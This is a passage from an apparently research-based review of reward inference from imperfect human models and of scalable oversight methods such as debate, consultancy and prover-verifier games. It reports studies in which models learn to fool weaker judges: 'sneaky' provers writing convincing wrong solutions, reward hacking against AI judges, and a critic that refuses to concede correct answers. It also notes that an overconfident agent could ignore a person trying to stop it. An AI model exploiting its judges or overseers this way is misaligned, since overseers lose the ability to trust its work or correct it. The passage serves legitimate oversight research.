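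If the person's true β is 1, they make this mistake 27% of the time. After seeing it, an agent that assumes β = 1 and starts with even odds ends up 73% sure of the wrong goal, which is appropriate because choices like this one point to the right goal 73% of the time. An agent that assumes β = 5 ends up 99.3% sure. If the person later tries to stop it, then under the rule from the off-switch game it should give way only if it expects them to err less than 0.7% of the time. An agent that overrates a person while learning from them can therefore end up ignoring them afterwards.

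Random mistakes matter less as the agent sees more choices. After 20 choices, a person with β = 1 will typically have picked the better option about 15 times, and both agents will favour the right goal, though the one that assumes β = 5 will be much too sure of it.

Systematic mistakes don't average out. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. An agent that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to the person as the distant one, or more. Further observations of the same person would strengthen this conclusion. In tests with simulated people, using the wrong model harmed the agent's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. When the agent knew the kind of irrationality, some kinds improved its inferences because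 they made the person's choices more informative.

Requiring a perfect human model would be impractical, so it matters how much small errors in the model can distort the goal an agent infers. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case, a small bias chosen to do harm can make the inferred goal wrong by any amount. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the goal is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Their experiments with simulated and human data support the theory, so better human models are likely to improve the inferred goals even if the models stay imperfect.

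When a designer is unsure whether people are trying to teach a robot or simply pursuing their goal, it may be safer to assume they are not teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in the setting it studies, treating an ordinary person as a teacher always does worse than treating a teacher as an ordinary person. Suppose somebody clearing a table takes the cups and leaves the plates. A robot that assumes they are teaching may conclude that the plates should stay, since a teacher would otherwise have avoided giving that impression. But the person may just have started with the cups.

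Language models may make the riskier mistake, since Liu and colleagues found that they expect people to be more rational than they are.

### Debate before a weaker judge

An overseer may be unable to check an answer alone but able to follow an argument about it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, a person or another model, picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that self-play teaches the debaters to argue for the truth.

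In debate training, the debaters are equals, but the judge is weaker. A debater learns to expect an opponent that can find its mistakes, which the method requires. It has no particular reason to overrate the judge, because its reward comes from the judge's actual verdicts. In this respect, debate training resembles training an Overcooked agent with a human model. A mismatch can still arise if the judge in training differs from the overseer who later relies on the agent.

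Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate without training the debaters. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the story, only the arguments and verified quotes from it. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, correct half the time, while the judge asks questions.

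| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each and keeping the one that a separate model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates, where an equally persuasive opponent argued the other side, and less accurate in consultancies, where no one did.

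Some of this benefit came from the debaters' ability to quote evidence from the story that the judge could not otherwise see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. But when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered alone, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

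In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to debate against itself on questions about stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo adjusted to match human verdicts. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants, which argue one side without an opponent, brought no such gain. They also showed the judge two independently written arguments, one for each side, without rebuttals. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so much of debate's advantage at that stage came from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttals.

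### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write maths solutions that a smaller model could check. The larger model, the prover, earned reward for convincing the smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. Between rounds, the verifier trained on both kinds of solution to tell them apart.

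The researchers then asked people to check solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Adapting to a weak model therefore carried over to people in both cases. A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's lower accuracy a legibility tax.

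*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by using two models. A fixed model solves the problem, and a second model learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. This made solutions more readable without lowering accuracy, but the evidence for readability is qualitative, and there has not yet been a study with people.

### Which judges does debate help?

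Carro and colleagues compared people and language models as judges of the same debates. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the 507 participants across the experiments began with a false belief about the general topic. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

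Even after a debate, these judges were often wrong. Grouping the judges and weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%.

The model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who tested debate with only one of these judges could conclude that it helps or that it does harm, depending on the model, so a model judge is an uncertain stand-in for a person.

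Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that separates the successes from the failures. One model proposed a solution to a coding problem or a visual puzzle, and a copy acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers:

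| Debater | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

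Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The gap in problem-solving doesn't explain when debate helped, since the third and fourth pairs have almost the same gap and very different results. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before relying on debate.

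The weakest judges may do better when models collaborate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison covers only one pair of arguing models. The paper suggests that weak judges find an agreed answer easier to verify, while stronger ones can learn from the debate. One risk of collaboration is that two models with the same blind spot will agree on a wrong answer.

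### Training against the judge

The arguing models were not trained during any of these three 2026 judging tests. Training them to persuade a weaker judge can make their arguments clearer, as it did for the helpful prover. It can also teach them to exploit the judge's errors, so that the judge approves more answers but fewer of its approvals are deserved. The chess agents that played alongside Maia showed these effects separately, helping a weak partner and tricking a weak opponent, and a judge can be in either position.

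Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured which effect is stronger when the judge stays fixed. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, whose reward was the remaining share of the votes. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

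| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the true answers. After accuracy peaked, training with the judge alone kept raising reward while accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy held. A developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so staying near the peak matters more than the 2 extra points.

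When the researchers weakened the judge further by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words, it lost reliability faster. Letting the solver answer the critic offset most of this loss, and accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will teach players to exploit the judge's errors by default unless developers restrict them. Their 150-word limit worked, but it leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake.

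Another experiment used the true answers to train the critic. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions well, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. Getting a weaker judge to accept the truth is a separate skill from knowing it, and ordinary self-play between equals gives no practice in persuading a weaker judge.

### Does the critic have to train too?

Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a critic not trained alongside the solver was no better than no critic, which would make self-play essential. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found no such benefit when it used selection instead of training. It had a model write many solutions and critiques for each problem and selected those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally raised the accuracy of the selected solutions, but selecting stronger critiques did not measurably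 raise it further.

The two results may not conflict. Choosing the best of ten or twenty attempts optimizes against the judge much less than a long training run does, and an untrained critic may be good enough until the solver has learned to get past it. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covered only 28 questions and couldn't have detected a small benefit. For a long training run, the evidence from actual training deserves more weight.

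### The gap between model and judge

It seems natural that a judge becomes easier to mislead as the agent pulls further ahead. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, carries the Elo rating over from games to test this idea. The study models oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and estimates how often the overseer succeeds at a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability:

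| Contest | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. Debate has much higher rates than the other contests, but these figures depend on fitted curves that estimate skill at each contest from general ability. They don't measure how often people have successfully overseen AI systems.

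Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect of the gap directly, though with small models. Two models learned grade-school maths with other models as judges, in 12 pairings. In one typical pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The larger of the two models improved by 5.4 points when rewarded for true answers instead, so its lack of progress was due to the judge.

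Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were misled less by the end (a correlation of −0.69). A judge's lead over the model was more weakly correlated with how badly it was misled (−0.30), and this result is compatible with no relationship. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead was misled sooner. This suggests that developers should measure a judge's own accuracy instead of relying on its lead over the model. But Wang cautions that 12 pairings can't fully separate the two explanations, and almost all the judges were at least as capable as the model they judged, whereas the concern is about overseers that are weaker than the model.

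None of these studies used human judges to train debaters. Kirchner and colleagues' result suggests that adapting to a weak model can carry over to people, but it comes from grade-school maths. Carro and colleagues found that people and weaker models responded differently to the same debates, which is a reason for caution. A direct test would train debaters with a model judge and have people judge their debates at several points in training. If people became less accurate while the model judge's approval kept rising, the debaters would have adapted to the model judge rather than to people.
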